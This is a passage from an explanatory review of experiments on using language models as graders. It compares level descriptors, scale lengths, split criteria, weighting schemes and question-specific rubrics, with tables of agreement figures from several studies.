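| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
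| Mistral v0.3 | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Naming the criterion raised the average correlation over the six models from 0.30 to 0.34, and describing the criterion and its scores raised it only to 0.36. The small models Llama 3 8B and Mistral gained more than 0.05 from the descriptions, GPT-4 Turbo gained almost nothing, and Phi-3 got worse. But correlation does not measure changes in how harshly the models scored, and such a change was the main effect of level descriptors in the essay experiments by Kucia and colleagues.

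Perplexity did surprisingly well. It beat every prompt for Mistral and, by 0.333 to 0.266, the detailed prompt for Prometheus-2, a model fine-tuned for grading. On criteria for how well a text presents its content, such as fluency, perplexity averaged 0.51 and prompting 0.44.

Two of these criteria, readability and harmlessness, account for much of that lead. For readability, perplexity reached 0.731 and the best prompt 0.341. For harmlessness, perplexity correlated perfectly with the human scores, which rarely happens with real ratings unless there are very few of them. Across the five other content criteria with separate figures, perplexity averaged 0.42, slightly less than any of the three prompts (0.43 to 0.47).

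### Taking away score descriptions and reference answers

Yamauchi and colleagues started with a full grading prompt and removed parts of it. They used BIGGEN-Bench, a collection of questions on nine kinds of task, including reasoning, tool use and following instructions. Each question has a reference answer and its own hand-written criterion, with a description of every score from 1 to 5. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored each answer five times, and they compared the average with the human score.

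| Prompt contains | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion with score descriptions, and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criterion with score descriptions only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

Removing the criterion lowered the correlation more than removing the reference answer did. Removing both lowered it by 0.18 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Llama, about twice the sum of the two separate losses. This suggests that the two parts overlap. A grader can guess much of what the criterion rewards from a correct answer, and the description of a 5 often shows what a correct answer contains.

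Written reasoning made up for some of the information missing from the prompt. With the full prompt, GPT-4o's correlation was about the same whether or not it explained its score first (0.666 and 0.664). With neither the criterion nor the reference answer, explaining the score first raised the correlation from 0.422 to 0.487.

The scores were almost as repeatable with the shorter prompts. Yamauchi and colleagues measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when repeated scores are identical and 0 when they are random. GPT-4o's five scores had an alpha of 0.908 with the full prompt and 0.896 with neither part. A model can apply the wrong standard consistently, so stable scores are not evidence that a bare scale is good enough.

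The descriptions of the middle scores mattered little. With only the descriptions of 1 and 5, the correlation was at least as high as with all five. The two ends show what the criterion is about, and the models could apparently order the answers in between from that. This result again concerns only the ordering, not where the models put the boundaries between scores.

### Why the two studies disagree

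Part of the clash comes from what the two teams compared. When Yamauchi and colleagues removed the criterion, they removed the score descriptions and also the statement of what to judge. The closest match in the Microsoft study is the generic prompt, not the one that names the criterion. Since the Microsoft prompts had no reference answers, the fairest comparison also leaves them out of BIGGEN-Bench:

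| Study and model | No criterion | Criterion and scores described | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murugadoss and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.469 | 0.055 |
| Murugadoss and colleagues, Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.367 | 0.068 |
| Yamauchi and colleagues, GPT-4o | 0.487 | 0.638 | 0.151 |
| Yamauchi and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.346 | 0.581 | 0.235 |

Both studies now show a clear gain, but it is about three times as large on BIGGEN-Bench. The kind of criterion might explain the rest. A model may know from its training what fluency is, whereas it can't guess what raters wanted from the answer to one particular question. If so, descriptions should also have helped in the Microsoft study wherever the criteria were tied to a task. The results for each dataset, averaged over the models, allow a rough test:

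| Dataset | Texts | Criterion named | Criterion and scores described | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | News summaries | 0.369 | 0.376 | +0.007 |
| OpinSummEval | Summaries of reviews | 0.342 | 0.328 | −0.014 |
| InstruSumm | Summaries written to instructions | 0.163 | 0.153 | −0.010 |
| TopicalChat | Conversations | 0.426 | 0.426 | 0 |
| Hanna | Stories | 0.262 | 0.318 | +0.056 |
| TheNextChapter | Stories | 0.273 | 0.340 | +0.067 |
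| Roscoe | Step-by-step reasoning | 0.349 | 0.392 | +0.043 |
| FLASK | Knowledge and problem solving | 0.409 | 0.408 | −0.001 |

The explanation fits only some of the results. As expected, descriptions didn't help with summaries but did help with reasoning. However, they helped most with stories, whose criteria, such as surprise and empathy, apply to any story. These criteria are unusual, and a scale like "surprise: 1 to 5" leaves much to the grader's interpretation. FLASK is the clearest exception in the other direction. It has criteria such as factuality and completeness, which depend on the task, but describing them made no difference.

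The results for logical correctness, another FLASK criterion, suggest why. GPT-4 Turbo's scores had a correlation of 0.68 with human scores, while Llama 3 70B's had a correlation of only 0.34. All the models except GPT-4 Turbo gave high scores to most of the illogical solutions. Telling a grader that a 5 requires sound logic doesn't help if the grader cannot find the mistake. Murugadoss and colleagues suspect that a model must be able to solve a problem before it can grade a solution.

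Some descriptions lowered the correlation with human ratings. For insightfulness, the correlation rose from 0.327 to 0.444 when the prompt named the criterion, but fell to 0.339 when it also described the scores. For metacognition, also from FLASK, the correlation fell from 0.436 to 0.330. The human raters may not have followed the written definitions closely, in which case a model that did would agree with them less.

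A description seems to help if it contains information that the model would not have assumed and can use. Many descriptions in BIGGEN-Bench probably contain part of the answer because they were written for one question, which is impossible for a description of completeness that has to fit every question. This would reconcile the two studies, but it also means the large gains on BIGGEN-Bench combine the effects of level descriptors and question-specific content. Neither team separated these effects by comparing a model's grading with general and question-specific descriptions of the same criterion. Answer quality also varies more in one dataset than in the other, which affects the size of any correlation.

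### Equal accuracy with different errors

The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All ten are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

In one task, the models marked 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The graders saw the question, Gemini's answer and the verified correct answer, and replied "true" or "false". The base prompt contained little more than the instruction to reply this way. The short prompt added fuller instructions and four examples, and the long prompt had detailed rules, a step-by-step procedure and 14 examples. Each model used every prompt at two levels of reasoning effort, producing 12,000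 verdicts per prompt. Reasoning effort did not significantly affect the results.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a grader's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. The numbers of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers follow from the published error counts:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.6% | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
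| Short | 96.8% | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
| Long | 96.0% | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

Accuracy hardly changed because it counts both kinds of error equally. The long prompt prevented 81 wrong acceptances and caused 150 wrong rejections, so total errors rose by only 69 in 12,000 verdicts, but leniency fell by 28.9 percentage points. The same pattern appeared on a smaller scale with OpenAI's gpt-oss 120b, which made 25 errors with the base prompt and 29 with the long one. Its wrong acceptances fell from 16 to 4, while its wrong rejections rose from 9 to 25. A developer using such verdicts as training rewards would see almost the same accuracy from a grader that mostly errs by rewarding wrong answers as from one that mostly errs by withholding rewards from right ones.

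The drop of 28.9 points reflects only a small change across all verdicts, because errors were rare. Wrong acceptances fell from 2.8% to 2.1% of all verdicts, and wrong rejections rose from 0.6% to 1.9%. The long prompt noticeably lowered the accuracy of two models, DeepSeek V4 Pro (from 98.1% to 93.7%) and GPT-5.6 Terra (from 97.4% to 93.5%), almost entirely because they rejected more correct answers.

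The long prompt also set a stricter standard. It required the grader to check the reasoning and to mark the whole response false for a single critical error, even if the final answer looked plausible. A model that follows these rules will reject some answers that match the verified solution, so the result reflects the stricter rules at least as much as the added detail.

Some of the extra rejections may also not have been mistakes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated a verdict as correct when at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort agreed on it, which settled 553 of the 600 answers. Only a third of the combinations used the long prompt, so if a few of those rejected an answer for a real flaw that the others ignored, the rejections counted as errors. The team decided the other 47 cases by hand, and on those the long prompt was slightly more accurate than the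 base prompt (66.3% to 61.8%). The overall decline in accuracy therefore comes entirely from the answers labelled by agreement between the models.

Changing the model affected leniency more than changing the prompt did. Leniency ranged from 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, a difference of 56.1 points. Gemini's leniency may be partly because it was marking answers from another Gemini model.

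### When the numbers on a scale mislead

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the ten models rate short sentences for sentiment and toxicity. Ten people had rated each sentence for sentiment and fifteen for toxicity, using a scale from 1 to 7 with a short description of each score. The models used this scale and three others: −3 to 3, 0 to 1, and 0 to 100. The team then converted all model scores to the 1-to-7 scale and calculated the bias, or offset.

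With the model and prompt unchanged, switching the scale moved the offset by up to 0.93 points. This maximum comes from the toxicity ratings and is mostly due to the scale from −3 to 3, on which the models overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points. A completely harmless sentence should get −3 on that scale, but zero looks like the natural score for a sentence with nothing wrong with it. A zero becomes a 4 after conversion, three points above the humans' 1. Without this scale, the largest shift was 0.29. Sentiment does have a neutral midpoint, and changing the scale moved its offset by at most 0.24.

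More detailed prompts reduced the problem. For toxicity, the average size of the offset fell from 0.21 points with the base prompt to 0.12 with the long one, which described the scores, and the mean absolute error fell from 0.68 to 0.50. For sentiment, the error barely changed (0.39 to 0.36). Much of the improvement in the offset came from fixing the misleading scale. Without that scale, the offset fell only from 0.14 to 0.11, but more detail still reduced the error for individual sentences by almost as much. The long prompts also contained more examples with human scores, so the descriptions may not account for all of the improvement.

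### Longer scales without descriptions

A scale from 0 to 100 offers finer distinctions than one from 0 to 5, but only if graders agree on what a score such as 62 means. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items included summaries, answers to questions, sentence pairs to compare for similarity, and possibly toxic remarks. Most prompts listed factors to consider but did not describe what each score meant.

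The team used an absolute-agreement ICC to compare each item's average human score with its average model score. Agreement was highest on the shortest scale, at 0.853, followed by 0.840 for 0 to 100 and 0.805 for 0 to 10. Mean absolute error, as a share of the scale, rose in the same order (11.1%, 11.5% and 12.2%).

These differences are small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The scale from 0 to 100 did not do worst, which suggests that a scale's length alone is not the problem. The ranking of the scales also varied with the task and the model. Agreement on sentence similarity was highest with 0 to 100 (0.928, against 0.905 for 0 to 5), while agreement on general chat answers was highest with 0 to 10 (0.570 against 0.517). Mistral 7B agreed most with the humans when it used the scale from 0 to 100.

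The weak result for the 0 to 10 scale may come partly from the human scores. Agreement among the six men was 0.904 on the 0 to 5 scale but 0.836 on the 0 to 10 scale, while agreement among the six women was nearly the same on both (0.933 and 0.932). The models' agreement with the men also dropped more than their agreement with the women. Six people per group are too few to conclude much about men and women in general, but the results suggest that a few raters used the 0 to 10 scale differently.

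Li and colleagues allowed fractions on all three scales, so a grader could express 74 out of 100 as 3.7 out of 5. In principle, this made the scales equally precise, and a grader with a fixed opinion of each answer could have given equivalent scores on all three. The models did not do this reliably. After conversion to a common range, each model's scores for toxic remarks agreed well across the scales, with an average ICC of 0.949. For chat answers, the average was only 0.740, and Mistral 7B's ICC was 0.479. The choice of scale apparently affects the scores more when the criterion is vague.

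A long scale is harder to use without descriptions because each grader has to choose more boundaries between neighbouring scores. If graders give only whole scores, a scale from 0 to 5 has five boundaries, one from 0 to 10 has ten, and one from 0 to 100 has a hundred. People may fall back on habits from other settings, such as treating 70 out of 100 as a mediocre mark, and models may pick up such habits from their training data. Nobody can write 101 descriptions that a grader could tell apart, so the practical alternative is to describe the two ends, or bands of scores. Yamauchi and colleagues found that describing the two ends was enough on a scale from 1 to 5, but nobody in these studies tested whether that holds for longer scales.

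Short scales also lose accuracy when graders can't use fractions. In the sentiment and toxicity ratings, where the prompts asked for whole numbers on every scale except 0 to 1, the two finer scales had a lower mean absolute error than the two seven-point ones (0.44 points against 0.55). The human reference was an average over ten or fifteen people, which is usually a fraction, so a model limited to seven whole numbers could rarely match it exactly. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also changed only the models' scale, while Li and colleagues changed the humans' scale too, so their results don't contradict each other.

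### Descriptors that give a score a meaning

Level descriptors can also help readers understand what a score means, a benefit that none of these experiments measures. The team behind Salamandra, a family of open multilingual language models, used a model grader to compare its models with others. The team knew of evidence in favour of coarser rubrics but still described the scores so that each would have a known meaning (*Salamandra Technical Report*, 2025).

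In Spanish, the 7-billion-parameter Salamandra model averaged 3.15 out of 5 for mathematical reasoning, while EuroLLM 9B averaged 4.35. With a bare scale, a reader could tell only which model the grader preferred and by how much. Descriptors also let the reader look up what an answer needs for a 3 or a 4 and decide whether that is good enough for a particular purpose.

The same aim limits how many levels a scale should have. Where the team could not describe five distinct levels, it used a yes/no scale, for example to grade whether a paraphrase was grammatical or a mathematical answer was correct. Some tasks have both kinds of score. The grader marked 63% of the 7-billion-parameter model's Spanish mathematics answers correct, and the model's reasoning score of 3.15 also indicates the quality of its working.

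However, a written description gives a score its meaning only if the grader follows it. In the essay experiments, some models marked grammar too harshly even with full descriptors. A described scale at least lets people find such mismatches, because anyone can take twenty answers that the model scored 3 and check whether they fit the description of a 3. A bare scale has no description to use for this check, or for a student to cite when disputing a mark.

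## Experiments that split one overall score into separate criteria

A grader who gives an essay a single overall score has to judge its argument, organization and language, decide how much each one matters, and turn the result into a number. Splitting the score into separate criteria makes each decision simpler. For example, it is easier to decide whether an email gives the right date than to decide how good the email is, and a reader can check the answer.

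Unlike an overall score, separate scores also show which requirements a text misses and therefore what to fix. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents a software tool that grades one criterion at a time. In one demonstration, a small model wrote reviews of ten scientific papers from a one-line instruction, and another model graded the reviews on ten yes/no criteria. The average score was 0.47. A model then rewrote the instruction using the list of failed criteria, and the average rose to 0.85, about the same as with an instruction written by experts (0.82).

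Splitting one overall score into criteria can cause two problems. When a model scores several criteria in one reply, it predicts each verdict from text that includes its earlier verdicts, so a few early passes can make later passes more likely. The rule used to combine the separate scores may also not match how people weigh the criteria. Kucia and colleagues avoided the second problem in their six-trait experiment because they compared each trait score with human scores for the same trait.

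### How correct criterion scores can give the wrong ranking

Suppose a landlord wants a short, polite email telling tenants that the water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 12. Two chatbots write one each, and a grader answers five yes/no questions about them without a single mistake:

| Criterion | Email A | Email B |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the right day and hours | no | yes |
| Has fewer than 80 words | yes | no |
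| Has a greeting and a sign-off | yes | no |
| Is polite | yes | yes |
| Avoids technical terms | yes | yes |
| **Points** | **4** | **3** |

Email A says the water will be off on Wednesday instead of Tuesday. Email B gives the right day but is 90 words long and has no sign-off. Email A gets the higher unweighted sum of criterion scores, but a person giving one overall score would almost certainly prefer B, perhaps by 4 to 2, because tenants who read A would not expect to lose water on Tuesday.

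Weights can fix this. If the right day counts three times, A gets 4 out of 7 and B gets 5. But an email with the right day that failed everything else would get only 3, less than A. For every email with the right day to score above every email with the wrong one, the day must weigh more than the other four criteria combined, and each new minor criterion raises the required weight.

Long rubrics make this harder. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, had experts write 2,593 criteria for 101 research tasks, about 26 per task, to grade reports by AI research agents. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5, with negative weights for errors. A report's score is

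score = Σ wᵢmᵢ / (sum of the positive weights),

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and mᵢ is 1 if the report satisfies it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. A weight of 4 or 5 marks a mandatory criterion, without which the report is fundamentally flawed. The formula does not enforce this. In a rubric with one criterion of weight 5 and twenty of weight 2, a report that fails the mandatory criterion and passes the rest still scores 40 out of 45, or 89%. A cap would enforce it, for example by limiting any email with the wrong day to 2 out of 5. Vision2Code, a benchmark in which a model grades images, uses score caps.

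Another option is to estimate the weights from human scores. Rao and Callison-Burch did this for RiceChem, a collection of 1,240 answers to four university chemistry exam questions. The data contained the teaching assistants' total marks and their yes/no decisions on 27 criteria, but no weights. A regression recovered weights close to whole numbers, and for three of the four questions the weighted sums explained at least 98.5% of the variance in the marks. The fit was this close because the assistants had evidently added up points themselves. Graders who score by overall impression may not follow any fixed set of weights.

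### One score or many for the same instructions

Huynh and colleagues tested both problems on the 250 LLM answers in InfoBench that three experts had graded with an overall score and with yes/no questions. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B graded the same answers in four ways. They gave an overall score, answered the yes/no questions in separate calls, answered them all in one call, or answered them in separate calls that included three scored examples.

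The team did not simply take the score that the model wrote. It averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the model gave to each. If a model puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5, its score is 4.4, and if it puts 70% on "yes", its score for that question is 0.7. These are the values of Kendall's tau:

| The model gave | GPT-4o, against the same kind of human score | GPT-4o, against human overall scores | Llama, against the same kind of human score | Llama, against human overall scores |
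|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.470 | 0.470 |
| Yes/no answers in separate calls | 0.464 | 0.474 | 0.445 | 0.421 |
| The same, with three examples | 0.471 | 0.459 | 0.426 | 0.424 |
| Yes/no answers in one call | 0.167 | 0.340 | 0.166 | 0.183 |

Asking the questions together in a single call hurt performance by far the most. Separate calls were significantly better for both models, meaning that the confidence interval for the difference, computed from 1,000 random resamples of the data, excluded zero. In the single call, the models leaned heavily towards "yes", while their answers in separate calls were distributed more like the experts'.

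The gap between 0.536 and 0.464 is harder to interpret, and the team did not test its significance. The first figure compares overall scores with overall scores, and the second compares yes/no answers with yes/no answers. If the team calculated the second figure answer by answer, as its description suggests, that figure also has a lower maximum, because human answers then take only two values and produce many ties. When a share p of them are "yes", even a model that gave every "yes" a higher probability than every "no" would reach a tau of only about √(2p(1 − p)), which is 0.71 if half the answers are "yes" and 0.57 if 80% are.

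The columns for human overall scores give a fairer comparison because the human scores stay the same. For these columns, Huynh and colleagues converted the yes/no answers into the share of questions answered "yes". Splitting still did worse than one overall score, by 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.05 for Llama.

Much of this shortfall probably comes from the conversion. The experts' share of "yes" answers correlated with their own overall scores at a tau of only 0.53 or 0.55 (the paper gives both figures). So a model that copied every expert answer would have predicted the experts' overall scores about as well as GPT-4o did by giving one score directly. Huynh and colleagues point out that the share of "yes" answers doesn't reflect how much each question matters, as in the example of the two emails. Noise in the overall scores must also contribute, since all three experts gave the same score to only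 26% of the answers.

### The essay experiments

For essays, the team used three questions from ASAP, a persuasive one (question 1) and two about a text the students had read (questions 4 and 6). Separate human scores for four or five criteria came from ASAP++, a later project that scored the same essays again. An edited version of the separate prompts added three scored examples and some context, for instance that graders should score an unfinished essay on the work the student had completed. The table gives Kendall's tau, averaged over the criteria for each question:

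| Question | Model | Overall score | Criteria in one call | Criteria in separate calls | Separate calls, examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 0.437 | 0.439 | 0.449 | 0.535 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.576 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.520 |
| 4 | GPT-4o | 0.695 | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.675 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.700 | 0.643 | 0.671 | 0.668 |
| 6 | GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.582 | 0.575 | 0.620 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.666 | 0.573 | 0.613 | 0.625 |

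Scoring each criterion in a separate call made much less difference here than on InfoBench. For Llama, separate calls were significantly better than one call on 11 of the 13 criteria, but the average gain was only 0.03. For GPT-4o, they were better on six criteria and worse on four. An essay usually has some quality on every criterion, so a model scoring them all in one call may be less likely to give a run of automatic passes than one answering a list of yes/no questions.

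Examples and context, by contrast, helped GPT-4o more than Llama. Compared with plain separate calls, they significantly improved GPT-4o's agreement on all 13 criteria, by as much as 0.11 on conventions in question 1. Llama's agreement improved significantly on two criteria and got worse on three. The experiment added the examples and the context together, so it can't show which of them helped GPT-4o. On InfoBench, examples hardly changed the results, probably because they came from other instructions and so did not show how to answer the questions at hand. In the essay experiment, the examples answered the same question as the essay the model was scoring.

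The table does not show whether splitting helps, because the overall scores and the criterion scores are compared with different human scores. The mismatch is largest for question 1. The overall ASAP rubric for that question mentions audience awareness and excludes spelling and grammar, whereas ASAP++ omits audience awareness and has a conventions criterion that covers spelling and grammar. Even if a model matched the human scores on every ASAP++ criterion, its results would still differ from an overall score that followed the ASAP rubric.

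Huynh and colleagues therefore combined the criteria cautiously, with a rule called Pareto dominance. Essay A beats essay B only if A scores at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. This avoids choosing weights but leaves many pairs undecided. Neither of the two emails in the example would win, because email A is shorter and email B has the right day.

With this rule and the edited prompts, the combined criteria predicted human overall scores about as well as a direct overall score on questions 4 and 6, with differences of at most 0.015 in either direction. On question 1, the combined criteria did worse than the direct score, with 0.401 compared to 0.437 when GPT-4o graded and 0.470 compared to 0.576 when Llama graded. The mismatch between the rubrics is one likely reason.

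Huynh and colleagues suggest another pattern, that splitting helps when the overall rubric is complicated, as it is for question 1. GPT-4o's results support this only weakly. When it scored all five criteria in one call, four of the criterion scores agreed with humans better than its overall score did, but one of those four was better by only 0.002. Llama's results contradict the pattern, since its overall score agreed with humans better than any of its criterion scores did.

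The models' overall and criterion scores also agreed with each other more closely than the humans' did. Across the three questions, this agreement ranged from 0.75 to 0.88 for GPT-4o and from 0.59 to 0.68 for the human raters. Huynh and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has a consistent understanding of essay quality. It could equally be a halo effect, which separate calls reduce but don't eliminate. Different people gave the human overall and criterion scores, which would lower human agreement under either explanation.

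### RAND's comparison of five designs

At RAND, an American policy research organization, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways to set up a model grader:

- Single rubric: the model reads the original rubric and gives one score.
- Split criteria: another model turns the rubric into a few weighted criteria with their own score descriptions.
- List of items: the model answers yes or no to each item on an existing list, in separate calls, and a program adds up the points.
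- Rewritten rubric: another model expands the rubric with an expert persona, decision rules and examples.
- Optimized prompt: a program searches for instructions and examples that reduce errors on AI-written practice answers.

Five models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, graded work that experts had already scored. It consisted of 235 school essays, 596 chatbot replies to harmful requests (from a collection called HarmBench), 48 long answers about biology, and 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier. Split criteria and lists of items were alternatives, so the team tried only one of them on each dataset. These are the mean absolute errors as a share of the scale, averaged over the five models:

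| Dataset | Single rubric | Split criteria | List of items | Rewritten rubric | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 0.129 | 0.156 | – | 0.135 | 0.258 |
| HarmBench | 0.119 | 0.257 | – | 0.454 | 0.205 |
| Biology answers | 0.168 | – | 0.146 | 0.182 | 0.215 |
| DNA orders | 0.058 | – | 0.092 | 0.117 | 0.190 |

Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default. Their main result is that it cut errors by 9 to 25 percentage points, but the weaker models in that comparison also used the single rubric, so the reduction reflects the choice of model. The comparisons within each model, shown in the table, provide the evidence about rubric design.

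There, splitting clearly did worse on HarmBench, where GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.098 to 0.235. On essays, three of the five models got clearly worse, but GPT-4.1 hardly changed (0.134 to 0.136). HarmBench is an odd choice for splitting because its score, from 0 to 3, is the number of people, out of three, who judged that a reply carried out the harmful request. When all three agree, the score is 0 or 3, but a weighted sum of nine graded parts will often fall between those values.

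The split criteria had their own problems. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote them, and the team fitted the weights to 85 AI-written practice answers. With the structure the team chose for essays, GPT-4.1 mini had an error of 0.090 on practice essays but 0.142 on real ones. In a published version of the criteria, structure and coherence make up 49% of the score and language only 8%, though the original rubric gives no such weights. This version also calls for evidence "from source texts", while RAND told its human graders that the essays needed none. The experiment thus shows that one automatic way of splitting a rubric did badly, but it didn't test criteria and weights chosen by the examiners.

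The published version of the optimized prompt for essays has a similar mistake. It specifies a score from 1 to 4, although the scale goes up to 6.

The list of items had neither problem on the biology answers, because experts wrote the items and the human score was a count of them. The list reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155 and also helped the two small OpenAI models, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly better with the single rubric. Most of these differences are uncertain because there were only 48 answers. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to apply many items in one prompt. But all five models did worse with the list on the DNA orders.

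Results from Sharma and colleagues also suggest caution about criteria written by models. When they had a model expand the experts' criteria with qualifiers and examples, agreement with human verdicts fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. Short examples in the experts' own criteria raised agreement by 0.01 to 0.03. Agreement is measured in macro F1, which combines how often the grader is right when it uses a label with the share of that label's true cases it finds, then averages across labels. Random guessing between two equally common labels would score about 0.50, so the expanded criteria left the graders close to guessing.

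### Judging one criterion at a time

Other researchers take the separate criteria as given and ask how best to apply them. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, collected 3,486 decisions on whether an LLM's answer met one requirement of an instruction. On a sample of these, they compared one call per criterion with one call for the whole checklist, with and without written reasoning. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on true "yes" cases and on true "no" cases, so guessing would score 50%:

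| Model | Whole checklist | Whole checklist, with reasoning | One criterion | One criterion, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 61.0% | 69.9% | 69.0% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.4% | 70.4% | 75.5% | 82.2% |

Judging one criterion at a time added 7 to 12 points, whether or not the model reasoned first. Pan and colleagues think a model with a long checklist is more likely to overlook an item. The gain varied greatly. For GPT-4.1 with reasoning, it was 26 points on conversations with several turns, but 2 points on instructions that set up a chatbot's role and rules.

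The way Pan and colleagues built the benchmark probably exaggerates the gain. Four models first judged whole checklists, and the team discarded every criterion on which the models agreed. For each remaining criterion, either at least one model had misjudged it when given the whole checklist, or the right answer was debatable. The same four models then judged these criteria one at a time, and where they agreed, the team used their answer as the correct label. Two stronger models settled the harder cases. Both the filtering and the labelling favour judging one criterion at a time. Human annotators agreed with the labels in 85% of a sample of 160.

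In a further test that does not depend on those labels, three models graded the same set of answers. When they graded a whole checklist at once without reasoning, the share of requirements they counted as met ranged from 55% for GPT-5.1 to 80% for GPT-4o. When they graded one criterion per call with reasoning, the range narrowed to between 62% and 74%. This requires a separate call for every criterion, or about 26 calls for each report in ResearchRubrics.

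These results agree with Huynh and colleagues' finding that separate calls work better for yes/no questions. The results don't conflict with RAND's advice, because Pan and colleagues never asked for an overall score. A model can answer each question more accurately in a separate call and still produce a total that ranks the graded answers worse than a single overall score would.

### Yes/no answers and partial credit

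A rubric with separate criteria also needs a set number of possible scores for each one. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge 303 research reports, with "satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied" as the options. Macro F1 against expert verdicts was 0.53–0.57, and rose to 0.72–0.76 when the team counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad ones.

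Part of this rise comes simply from merging two labels, which erases every disagreement between them and raises the score expected from guessing. Random guessing gives a macro F1 of about 0.33 with three equally common labels and 0.50 with two. On a scale where guessing is 0% and perfect agreement is 100%, the results are roughly 29% to 35% with three labels and 43% to 52% with two. Yes/no verdicts still score higher, but by less than in the raw figures. The models chose from three options in both cases, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have answered a plain yes/no question.

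Merging the labels lowered the three research agents' average scores by 0.06 to 0.08 and left their ranking unchanged. Partial credit made little difference to how systems ranked over many tasks, but it matters more to a student whose answer is half right.

Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar difference between kinds of criteria in CHARM-100, a set of 100 AI-written chatbot conversations. Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label for factual accuracy, a yes/no criterion, in 87% of cases. On four criteria with graded scales, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it matched the label exactly in 38% to 58% of cases and came within one step in 85% to 93%. Yes/no labels are easier to match by chance. Factual accuracy was also the only yes/no criterion, so the gap may arise because it is easier to judge than criteria such as helpfulness. A model also wrote the reference labels, so these figures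 measure agreement with another model more than with people.

The separate scores showed that Gemini recognized 70% of the replies labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long, a weakness that an overall score would have hidden.

Yes/no criteria don't make graders equally harsh either. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade reports by three research agents on 931 yes/no criteria. The two graders agreed on 78.5% of verdicts and ranked the agents in the same order, but Claude gave OpenAI's agent 0.62 and Gemini gave it 0.77. With a criterion such as "explains the main limitation", the grader still has to decide how much explanation is enough.

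## Experiments with rubrics written for one particular question

A criterion such as "explains the main limitation" leaves the grader to decide what the main limitation is. If the question has a known answer, the rubric's writer can specify in advance what earns each mark, such as one mark for stating conservation of energy and another for using the right height. Such a rubric supplies subject knowledge and also shows how the human graders divided the marks, which a model could not work out from even perfect knowledge of the subject.

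### Listing the phrasings that earn a mark

Chen and Wan (2024) tested how much a list of acceptable phrasings helps in *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations*. Students in an introductory mechanics course had explained in writing how they solved three exam problems. GPT-4o marked each explanation on three yes/no items, without seeing a reference answer or scored examples.

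In one problem, a compressed spring shoots a ball straight up, and students calculate its speed at a height h above the spring. The third item gives a mark for using the right height in the gravitational energy. The ball starts from the compressed spring, so it rises by h + L₀ − L, where L₀ is the spring's relaxed length and L its compressed length. With m for the ball's mass and g for gravity, the item had these versions, slightly shortened here:

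- Simple: The gravitational energy term has a form like mg(h + L − L₀), and is not just mgh or mgL.
- Detailed: The same sentence, followed by accepted forms such as mg(h + L₀ − L) and mgh + mg(L₀ − L), and a warning that mgh alone earns nothing.
- Rewritten: The student indicates that the height in the energy term is not simply h. The two parts may stand on different sides of the equation, or the student may explain the adjustment in words.

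The simple item has L and L₀ the wrong way round, a slip that the accepted forms in the detailed version correct.

The table shows how often GPT-4o matched a human grader on all three items, averaged over two human graders. The last two columns differ only in the rubric.

| Problem | Answers | Two humans match | GPT-4o, simple rubric | GPT-4o, detailed rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds on two water slides | 96 | 74.0% | 67.7% | 74.0% |
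| Ball and spring | 83 | 72.3% | 63.9% | 63.9% |
| Collision of two boulders | 77 | 70.1% | 71.4% | 57.8% |

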